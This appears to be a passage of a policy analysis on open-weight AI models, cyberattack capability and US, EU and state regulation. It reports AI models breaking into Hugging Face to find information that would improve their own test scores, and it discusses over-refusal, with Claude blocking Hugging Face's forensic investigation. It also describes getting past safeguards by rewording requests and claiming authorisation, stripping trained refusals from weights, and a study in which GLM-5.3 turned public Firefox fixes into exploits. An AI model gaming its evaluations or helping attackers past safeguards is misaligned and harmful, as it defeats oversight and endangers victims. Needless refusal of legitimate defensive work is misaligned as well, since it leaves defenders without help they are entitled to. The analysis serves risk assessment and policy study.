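GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyberattack tasks set by the safety nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. It also refused none of the biology tasks, which covered knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyberattack test on it.

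In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's CAISI reports that the model refused most of 30 requests with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. It also resisted the well-known tricks for getting round refusals. But it never refused when CAISI had it write exploits over many steps with no openly malicious purpose. Researchers who defend systems write exploits too, so a model trained to allow their work will also help an attacker who does not state a malicious purpose.

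*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their usual safeguards. Fasano and colleagues wrote for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this comparison, but the government testers found similar problems with other open models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks.

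Better training would give only limited protection, because anyone with the weights can easily undo trained-in safeguards, as people did with Ergo within a day. Refusals may deter a casual misuser, and they still work when a host serves the original model, but they do little against a capable criminal with a private copy.

Closed models also have flaws, but their suppliers can still fix them. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of general methods for getting round the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

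The months in the table therefore understate how much an open release changes for attackers. CAISI and AISI switch off a closed model's external safeguards to measure its full ability, but ordinary customers cannot. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about as capable as Mythos 5, but only approved users can access Mythos 5, and Anthropic monitors their requests. A downloadable model may give most attackers their first real access to that level of ability, even though a closed model reached it months earlier. This makes its marginal risk larger than test scores alone suggest.

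### What the simulations leave out

Nobody was defending the networks that the models attacked. The Last Ones has no staff watching for intruders and no software to stop them, and a model is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. The designers also made sure there was a route through the network, and the attacker starts with access that a real criminal would first have to obtain. The new networks AISI used in December have stronger security but still no human defenders, and AISI warns that success on them does not necessarily mean a model could break into a well-defended network.

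This is somewhat reassuring for a bank, but less so for the pension company, because no one there watches the network at night. However, the pension company's systems may not contain a convenient path like the one in the test.

The tests may understate the danger in other respects. AISI did not try to get the best performance from the open models, so it thinks its results are slightly too low. It also measured what a model can do without human help. A criminal with some skill could step in when the model gets stuck, or use it only for the parts of the job it does well. GLM-5.2 completed on average about a third of the steps in The Last Ones, which counts as a failure in the test but might save a human attacker several hours.

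### Have attackers used open-weight models?

There is little public evidence of real attacks with open-weight models. In August, the company Dream reported that someone had used "open-source AI agents" in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. Open-source agent software can run on a closed model, so this report does not establish that the attackers used an open-weight model.

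Better-documented cases involve closed models. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that private AI agents could transform cybercrime by letting criminals manage teams of agents that break into a network and spread through it, with no supplier watching. As evidence that such methods already exist, Saxe cites Anthropic's reports on an extortion campaign and an espionage campaign whose perpetrators used Claude. Closed models also carried out the break-in at Hugging Face in July.

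Known cases would come mostly from closed models even if criminals used both kinds equally. Anthropic could document those campaigns because they ran through its own service. Someone who runs GLM-5.3 on a private server leaves no such record with Z.ai, so investigators have to rely on traces left on the victim's machines, which may not reveal which model wrote the code. For now, the claim that open-weight models have made cybercrime worse is based on what they can do in tests, and the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence against it.

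## Do open-weight models help small defenders more than attackers?

People who defend computers can download the same models as people who attack them. Supporters of open weights often argue that defenders gain more from this, and that small defenders gain most. Their argument has four steps:

1. Attackers will have strong models whatever rules governments make.
2. Defenders need models of similar strength.
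3. Suppliers of closed models refuse some security work and reserve their strongest security models for selected customers.
4. Open weights therefore protect everyone those suppliers leave out.

Attackers can get strong models now, because nobody can withdraw GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. In June, Anthropic forecast in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have models like its restricted Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 less than three months later, sooner than Anthropic expected.

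Attackers may not get every future model as quickly, since a developer might keep its strongest model private or a law might delay some releases. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on better security. But even if attackers always get the models eventually, a delay of a few months gives software makers time to fix flaws.

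Defenders need models as strong as the attackers' for some jobs but not others. A programmer trying to find flaws in a widely used program before criminals do needs a model about as good as theirs. The pension company mostly needs to install updates, back up its files and secure its logins, and a stronger model would help little with these tasks.

There is good evidence on whether closed suppliers refuse or ration security work. It is harder to test whether open weights protect the people left out, because a release also reaches attackers whom the suppliers would have shut out. Defenders and attackers both took up GLM-5.2 within two weeks of its release in June. The software company Graphistry called it the first open-weight model it would recommend for serious security work, while users of Russian-language hacking forums discussed how easily they could get round its safeguards, Axios reported.

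### Defenders whom closed models refused

The best-documented refusal came when Hugging Face asked Claude to help investigate the July break-in. The company had to submit the attacker's real commands and code to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded actions, and Claude's safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead and finished the job in hours, though such work normally takes days.

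华 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭攻击取证受阻，只能靠国产GLM 5.2救场？*, reports that after Hugging Face was attacked, it advised other defenders to have a tested model ready on their own infrastructure before an attack.

Few small organisations could follow that advice. Hugging Face is an AI company with its own engineers and servers. The pension company would probably have to send its logs to an outside host, losing the privacy benefit, and it would still need someone who could understand the results.

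OpenAI acknowledges in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that restrictions meant to prevent harm have created friction for people acting in good faith. It gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from a programmer fixing a product or from someone planning to attack it.

Criminals can get past the same safeguards. Uren describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The security group OALABS Research obtained the hacker's working files, which covered more than 1,000 sessions. GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its supplier's policy, and Opus flagged nine. Each time, the hacker reworded the request, insisted that the work was authorised, and got help.

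In these two cases, closed suppliers' safeguards blocked a company that was investigating a crime but did not stop a man who was committing one. The comparison is inexact because the models were different, and suppliers may have improved their safeguards since. The cases still show a weakness of filters that screen requests without information about who is making them. Nobody knows how often these filters block defenders, because most people who get a refusal try another model and don't tell anyone.

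### Who gets vetted access?

Closed suppliers mainly respond by verifying users and then relaxing the safeguards for them. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The listed price for participants was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, more than six times the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

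In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. They had to meet its security requirements. It chose organisations where a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them an attack could affect more than 100 million people. A ten-person claims company would not meet that criterion, but a volunteer who maintains a small, widely used piece of software might. Anthropic said it would give priority to maintainers of critical open-source software when it next expanded the project.

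Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced security tools. About 200 organisations had access through Glasswing in June, or one in a thousand if 200,000 needed it. The company planned to reach many more through its Cyber Verification Program, which would allow particular defensive tasks. It also sells Claude Security, which scans a customer's code with a publicly available model.

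Small organisations benefit from Glasswing without joining it. Mozilla used an early version of Mythos Preview on Firefox and fixed 271 flaws in a single release, according to its technology chief, Bobby Holley (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anyone who installed that release got the fixes.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February, is open to more people. Individuals can prove their identity through an automated check. In April, OpenAI said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Approved users get existing models that refuse less security work, but are still forbidden to create malware or test other people's systems without permission. Users who provide further evidence that they are defenders can ask for models trained specially for security.

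A volunteer maintainer can apply without belonging to a company. OpenAI had also given more than 1,000 open-source projects access to free security scanning by April. However, OpenAI may limit access to these models for customers who want it to keep no logs, which could be a problem for a small firm with confidential files.

The strongest security models remain harder to get. OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two levels, Blue for defensive work such as reviewing code and investigating incidents, and Red for simulated attacks. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that GPT-6 Cyber, launched on 5 November, went first to a few approved Red customers. Google's similar scheme, Fairwind, gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber safeguards.

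TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026) lists prices of $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens. Red customers must also use single sign-on, which lets an employer control all its staff's accounts from one place and which many small offices have never needed.

Some smaller organisations will get financial help. In September, OpenAI pledged $1 billion for subsidised access, training and technical support, starting in the United States. *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools* (Coker, 2026) lists water, electricity, local government, non-profits and banking among the sectors that will benefit. A pilot for public bodies and water systems includes guided training, which may help a town with one IT worker more than access to a stronger model would. A small software company or shop does not clearly belong to any of these sectors.

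Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as an alternative to such restrictions. As Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters in August, the company argued that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and smaller security teams. It also offered to audit selected open-source projects. Yet Z.ai planned its own trusted-access programme for the model's most sensitive functions.

Closed suppliers restrict access to their strongest models, but small security teams and volunteer maintainers can get useful ones by proving who they are. This works worst for organisations outside the favoured countries and sectors, those that cannot let a supplier keep their logs, and those that apply only after an attack has begun. The intruders at Hugging Face spread through its systems over a weekend, so waiting for approval would have been little use. Hugging Face recommends that organisations prepare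 their own server in advance, but those that can do so could also apply for vetted access in advance, and most small organisations would find the application easier.

### How GLM-5.3 turned fixes into attacks

The code change that fixes a security flaw can reveal where the flaw was. Firefox is an open-source browser, so anyone can read such changes before users receive them. The time between the publication of a fix and its arrival on users' computers is called the patch gap.

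*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test of whether an open-weight model could exploit this gap. The team at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 a current version of Firefox, simple tools and only the information public on that version's release date. They told it to look for fixes that users did not have yet, then left it to work alone for up to 48 hours. To succeed, it had to build a web page that would copy a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything.

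GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions tested. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) reports that these were all the versions current between 17 September and 26 October. The computing cost about $1,000 per version, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. Ament and colleagues described the task to the model as a security exercise. None of the companies whose services they used, including Z.ai, blocked the work.

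The $1,000 excludes a lot of preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research, which included running early trials and building a realistic offline test environment. An attacker starting from nothing would also have to spend more than $1,000, unless someone shared a working set-up.

The six results are not independent either, because attacks on the most recent versions all combined a published fix with the same unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported this flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, making similar attacks harder. The team also spent about $100,000 trying to attack Google's Chrome browser in the same way and failed, though a stronger model or better instructions might have done better.

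Closed models had already shown this ability. In an earlier study, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to build eight working attacks from 18 Firefox fixes and eight more from 21 fixes to Windows, whose source code is not public. Anthropic's publicly available models could also build some attacks, but only after Anthropic turned off their safeguards. GLM-5.3 gave the same kind of help to people who lacked rare expertise and could not get past a closed supplier's controls.

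### Why late updaters can lose

The danger to a user depends on how long the attacker takes and how long the user waits:

days exposed = days from a fix's publication to its installation − days needed to build an attack

If the result is below zero, the user is safe from attacks built from that fix. Suppose a software maker publishes a fix and sends out the update a week later. One organisation installs the update the day it is sent out, and another waits 30 more days. The table compares an attacker who needs a month to build an attack with one who uses a model and needs two days.

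| Organisation | Exposure if the attack takes 30 days | Exposure if the attack takes 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| Installs on day 7 | 0 days | 5 days |
| Installs on day 37 | 7 days | 35 days |

The faster attack adds 5 days of exposure for the prompt organisation and 28 for the late one. If the late organisation used the same model to plan its updates and cut its delay by 10 days, it would still be exposed for 25 days, far more than before the model existed.

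These numbers are invented, but the problem is common. Most cyberattacks exploit known flaws that the victim has not yet fixed, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Organisations often have good reasons to delay. Staff may need to test an update in case it crashes other software, and many updates require switching systems off for a while. A model can help decide which update is most urgent, but somebody still has to install it and fix anything that breaks.

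Defenders' own discoveries add to this work. Glasswing found more than 10,000 serious flaws in its first weeks, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that progress is now limited by how fast people can verify, disclose and fix them. Shao reports that researchers using GPT-6 Cyber built working attacks for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. Every published fix protects those who install it but also gives attackers a clue they can use against those who do not. This would happen even if defenders used only closed models, but an open release lets more attackers use the clue.

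The effect on a small organisation therefore depends partly on who looks after its software. If the pension company's email and files are on a cloud service, the supplier installs the fixes and may have used AI to find the flaws. An old server in the office stays vulnerable until someone updates it. Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers keep fixes private until they are ready to send them out, and then release them faster. Firefox and Chrome now send updates every week, but that may still be too slow when an attack takes less than two days to build.

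### The PHP emergency

An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, but millions of websites then needed to install the fixes before attackers could exploit the flaws.

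News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before defenders could respond. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no large-scale attacks.

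Defenders seem to have handled the first five days well, which counts against the most pessimistic predictions. But five days is too short to judge the effect on organisations that update late. The BBC has staff who can restrict a website at short notice, while a charity with a site that a volunteer set up years ago depends on its hosting company or that volunteer. There is also no evidence that the attackers used an open-weight model, so the episode is better evidence about whether organisations can install fixes in time than about the effects of open release.

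### Does broad access favour attackers?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the July letter in a statement on Anthropic's website. He agreed that open weights widen access to AI and give customers more control, and he opposed a ban. But he rejected the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more. He wanted models tested before release to settle the question.

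Amodei's main example was biology. A capable model might let someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even if everything went well. Software is more hopeful, because a company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day. That advantage is smaller for organisations that install fixes late, so Amodei's worry applies more to a rarely updated office server than to a phone that updates automatically.

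Anthropic also hopes AI will eventually give defenders a permanent advantage in cybersecurity, and its plan depends on letting them use powerful models first. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls this temporary head start a "defender's window". Glasswing gave its partners between four and five months with Mythos Preview before GLM-5.3 came out. An open release gives everyone the model at once. A criminal can start using it that day, while a small organisation may take months to buy a tool, test it and train someone. Both companies sell the restricted access they recommend, so their advice calls for caution, but their point about timing is sound.

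Supporters of open weights can answer that keeping weights closed does not always prevent attacks. *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were looking for information that would improve their test results. OpenAI had never published those models' weights.

The hacker who broke into at least 14 companies did not need an open model either. These cases are good evidence that closed models cause harm, but they do not show that open models cause less. After the break-in, OpenAI paused parts of its testing and added safeguards, but such measures would not affect downloaded copies of a model.

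The effects probably differ among small organisations. Open-weight models help small security firms and skilled volunteer maintainers, especially if closed-model suppliers have refused them access. An organisation that only uses other people's software gets little direct protection from open-weight models, and may well be worse off if it installs updates late.

### What would settle the question?

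A controlled exercise could measure whether open-weight models help attackers or small defenders more. Researchers could build copies of a typical small office network and have a part-time IT worker try to defend them, which AISI's simulations lack. They would run the exercise once with neither side using an open-weight model and once with both sides using the same one. If attackers broke into 10 of 100 networks without the model and 20 of 100 with it, the model would have helped attackers more. Because real attackers can also misuse closed models, a third run should give attackers a closed model with its normal safeguards, to show how much harm the open release adds.

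Records of real attacks could show whether attackers are exploiting flaws before late updaters install the fixes. For each major flaw, researchers need to know when the fix became public, when the first attack happened and when half of small organisations had installed the fix. Insurers and companies that investigate break-ins hold some of this information. If open models make it more dangerous to delay installing a fix, break-ins should have risen faster after August 2026 at late updaters than at organisations that update automatically. Closed models improved over the same period, so investigators would also have to look for traces of which model an attacker had used.

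Suppliers of closed models could provide the missing figures on how they ration access. They know how many small firms and volunteers apply for vetted access, how many they reject, how long approval takes and how often appeals show that they blocked legitimate work. If most applicants were approved within a day, the main defensive arguments for open weights would be privacy and the fear of losing access. But if most small applicants waited weeks or never heard back, a downloadable model might be the only strong model they could use in an emergency.

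## What do current laws require of open-weight models?

Neither the United States nor the European Union has a law that forbids publishing a model's weights because the model is good at cyberattacks. The US government reviews leading models before release if their developers agree, but it reportedly excludes open-weight models. The EU's AI Act partly exempts open-source models, except the most powerful ones. California and New York regulate only developers that use very large amounts of computing power. All these rules require little of small organisations, but they require more of the large developers whose models those organisations use.

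### Two precedents from the Biden administration

In October 2023, President Biden ordered a study of models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, published its report in July 2024. The agency found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, but also too little to rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to monitor the risks, decide which signs of danger would matter, and act if they appeared. It assessed marginal risk by comparing open models with closed ones and with existing tools. The report's conclusion is now more dated than its method, because the models of 2024 were far weaker at cyberattacks than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

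In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued an export rule for model weights. Companies would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The rule exempted published weights because the department thought their benefits outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since a foreign buyer could download the stronger model. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule.

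### The executive order of June 2026

Current US policy rests on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers of such models could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other "trusted partners", and could help choose those partners.

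The order does not mention open weights. Its section on frontier models states that nothing in that section authorises compulsory licensing or approval for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models. That wording would clearly cover publishing weights.

Another part of the order may help some small organisations. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing budgets, which leaves the funding for this help unclear.

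The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This applies whether they use a downloaded model or a service like Claude.

### What reporters learned about the August framework

The White House showed the finished framework to leading AI companies on 4 August but did not publish it, so outsiders know its terms only from press reports, which rely mostly on unnamed sources. Three people familiar with the policy said it would not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).

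Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the developer has to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who uses it. Small developers might find those conditions hard to meet, but Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework.

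Axios also reports a clause under which nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models once they are released. In the weeks before release, a developer that intends to publish a model still keeps the weights private. Whether the government would treat the model as open or closed during that time depends on wording that the public has not seen.

Reports also differ on whose open models are exempt. Hess's *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026) and Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) describe an exemption for models made by US companies, while other accounts refer to open models in general. The difference may have little practical effect, because Chinese developers have no duty to join a voluntary American scheme, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that officials are considering separate measures against Chinese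 models.

The exemption may not last. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open weights. Xinhua also reports that an exempt open model might need review later if its abilities improved sharply.

Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview, so the companies with most reason to follow the framework have had the least information about it. Critics quoted by Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, worry that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. A startup that wants to publish a strong model therefore has to rely on newspaper reports that it is exempt.

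The framework was still unpublished by the autumn, despite pressure to release it. One policy researcher filed a freedom-of-information request in August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still secret on 10 September. In early October, two Democratic senators asked officials about industry's influence on the document, according to Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026). It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System* (2026) reported that outsiders could not establish which models it covers, among other things.

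### How voluntary is the review?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026), also by Conner, argues that developers cannot really refuse. It cites the export controls placed on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, ten days after Trump signed the order, and OpenAI's restricted launch of GPT-5.6 two weeks later. OpenAI made that model available to everyone only after the administration agreed in July. A company that had seen what happened to Anthropic would have had good reason not to refuse.

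The export controls can legally coexist with the order's promise not to create a licensing system, although Conner sees a contradiction between them. The promise covers only what the frontier-model section authorises, and a later section preserves powers that agencies already have under other laws. The order therefore does not protect developers from export controls.

Those controls work less well on open weights. US export rules generally exclude technology that its owner has published, and no order to a developer could retrieve the copies people have downloaded. The government would have its best chance to act before publication, if it learned that an American company was about to release a dangerous model. An informal request might be enough then, as it was with OpenAI.

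Congress may replace this arrangement. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block models it considers unsafe. If that power covered open weights, it could be the first standing federal limit on their release. The Center for American Progress wants any restriction on a model, open or closed, to come with public disclosure and a right to go to court. Those safeguards would matter to small developers, which have no lobbyists to negotiate with the White House.

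The US administration's latest technology strategy, published in August, does not commit to promoting open weights. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, found no mention of them in the 24-page document, although it lists AI among 15 critical technologies. The strategy describes its lists as incomplete, and the White House still has to produce a separate plan for AI.

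### What the EU exempts

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A small developer that trains a modest model from scratch may therefore fall outside these duties.

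Above that level, the duties depend on whether the model is open-source and whether it poses what the Act calls "systemic risk".

| Duty of the developer | Closed model | Open-source model | Open or closed model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to businesses that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
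| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for serious risks, reduce them, report incidents and secure the model | No | No | Yes |

The exemption spares open developers paperwork that would partly duplicate what they publish anyway. They still have to summarise their training data and respect copyright, because the weights do not reveal what data went into them.

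The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a less heavily trained model because of its abilities or reach, and a developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, because the danger from a very capable model does not depend on its licence. According to the Act's preamble, some protective measures are harder to apply after an open release, so regulators need to know about such a model early.

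A rule of thumb shows which models are likely to cross the line. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token, where the active weights are those the model uses for each token:

training operations ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

Kimi K3 has 104 billion active weights, so its training would reach 10²⁵ operations after about 16 trillion tokens. Its smaller predecessor, K2, was trained on 15.5 trillion, so K3 has probably passed that threshold. Amazon's Ergo, with 55 billion active weights, would need about 30 trillion tokens to reach it. Qwen3.8-27B, which uses all its 27 billion weights for every token, would need about 62 trillion. Models that fit on an office workstation will mostly stay in the lighter category, but the largest open models may not.

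### Which licences qualify

To claim the exemption, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets people use, study, change and share it freely, and must publish the weights along with information about the model's structure and use. The developer does not have to publish the training code or the full training data, so the Act's test is easier to meet than the Open Source Initiative's definition.

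Under the Commission's guidelines, developers lose the exemption if their licence limits a model to research or non-commercial use, or restricts users once they reach a certain size. Developers may require credit and forbid some clearly dangerous uses, provided the terms are proportionate and do not discriminate. They also lose the exemption if they charge for access to the model, though they can sell optional services such as technical support.

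Apache 2.0, which covers Qwen3.8-27B, should qualify. Meta's Llama 3.2 licence does not, because it restricts companies with very large numbers of users. The licences for Kimi K3 and Ergo probably also fail, because of their revenue thresholds.

That failure could help a small business, because a developer without the exemption must give information about the model's abilities and limits to firms that build it into their products. The pension company would have a better claim to these documents if it built its letter-writing system on Ergo rather than Qwen, though it would still need someone who could understand them.

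A licence can also shift duties from a model's developer to a firm that uses it. Under the guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU market, a firm that builds the model into a system and offers that system there may count as the model's provider, the party responsible for it under the Act. Meta's licence for Llama 4 grants no rights to companies based in the EU. A European startup that ignored this restriction could breach the licence and also take on duties that would otherwise fall to Meta.

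### When fine-tuning makes a firm responsible

The Commission's guidelines treat a firm that modifies a model as the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training computation. Firms that make smaller modifications do not take on the same duties under the Act.

Suppose a developer trained a base model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. A third of that is 10²⁵. A firm then fine-tunes the model, which has 100 billion active weights, on 10 billion tokens:

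6 × 100 billion × 10 billion = 6 × 10²¹ operations

The firm has used less than 1/1,600 of the computing power that would make it a provider. It would have to train on nearly 17 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations.

When a firm updates a model in the ordinary way, the number of active weights is the same as in the original training, so the guideline's test is whether the firm trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. Hardly any small organisation has that much text or could afford to process it.

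Firms often do not know how much computation went into a base model. When they do not, the guidelines use a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The firm in the example would still use less than 1/500 of the higher figure.

The pension company would be even further below. Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B once on 500 old claims of 11,000 tokens each would involve processing 5.5 million tokens and use about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations. Even the lower figure is about 37,000 times that amount.

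The guidelines base their threshold on computation, which is a poor measure of danger. A firm could remove a model's safeguards using far less computation than the threshold. The guidelines also do not bind the courts, which make the final decision on what the Act means. A firm below the threshold still has to follow the rules on how it uses the model.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not fine developers under these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, examine models, order developers to reduce risks and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. This later deadline covers DeepSeek's R1 but not Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026.

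The Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Such an order could end access to a closed model throughout the EU, but it could stop only official downloads of an open one. Fines may be hard to collect from a developer with no office or sales in Europe. The rules will probably most affect American and European companies that do business in the EU, and the tests that developers run before releasing a model.

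In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed in May 2026 to postpone the main duties on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI inside regulated products, the duties would apply from August 2028. The Commission's proposal would not change the open-source exemption or the 10²⁵ threshold.

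The delay matters more to small users than the rules for developers do. An open-source licence does not exempt a high-risk use from the rules. If the pension company handled claims for a state scheme and its model helped to decide who qualified for benefits, the company could have to manage risks, keep records and have people supervise the system. If the model only drafted letters after staff had made the decision, the company would have a good argument that this use is not high-risk.

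### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Later fine-tuning by the developer counts towards the total.

Any developer above that level must publish basic information about a new model when releasing it. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. Developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from these large developers.

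SB 53 has no exemption for open-weight models. But it avoids the problem that Nobel and colleagues saw in the vetoed SB 1047, because developers can meet all of SB 53's requirements without controlling other people's copies of their models. Reporting incidents will be harder for developers of open-weight models, who may never hear about misuse on a private server.

SB 53 doesn't cover firms that fine-tune someone else's model, unless they themselves use 10²⁶ operations. It also doesn't cover nearly any of the startups and universities that train their own models, because training on that scale is far beyond their budgets. A company with less than $500 million in revenue that did train on that scale would have to meet only the shorter list of duties.

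The law may also not cover some of the most capable open-weight models. By the same rule of thumb, Kimi K3 would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, ten times the number needed to pass the EU's threshold. Moonshot may have used a lot of extra computation after the main training, but K3 is probably below California's threshold despite its results in cyberattack tests. Distillation widens this gap in the law, because a developer can gain abilities from a stronger model without repeating the computation that produced them. State officials must recommend any changes to the definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027.

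SB 53 also sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that could help organisations below the thresholds, such as researchers and startups, run or train models. The state would still have to fund the cluster.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, and signed the amendments in March 2026. The amended law relies on transparency and reporting, and drops the legislature's original ban on large developers releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

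The amended thresholds, which largely match California's, are 10²⁶ operations for a frontier model and $500 million in revenue for a large developer. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The law excludes accredited universities and colleges that do academic research.

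The federal government may override both states' laws. Trump's order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, but Congress could override one. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would suspend state AI laws for three years, and the September Senate draft would also override them. This would change little for most small organisations, since neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act applies to them.

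### What small organisations owe

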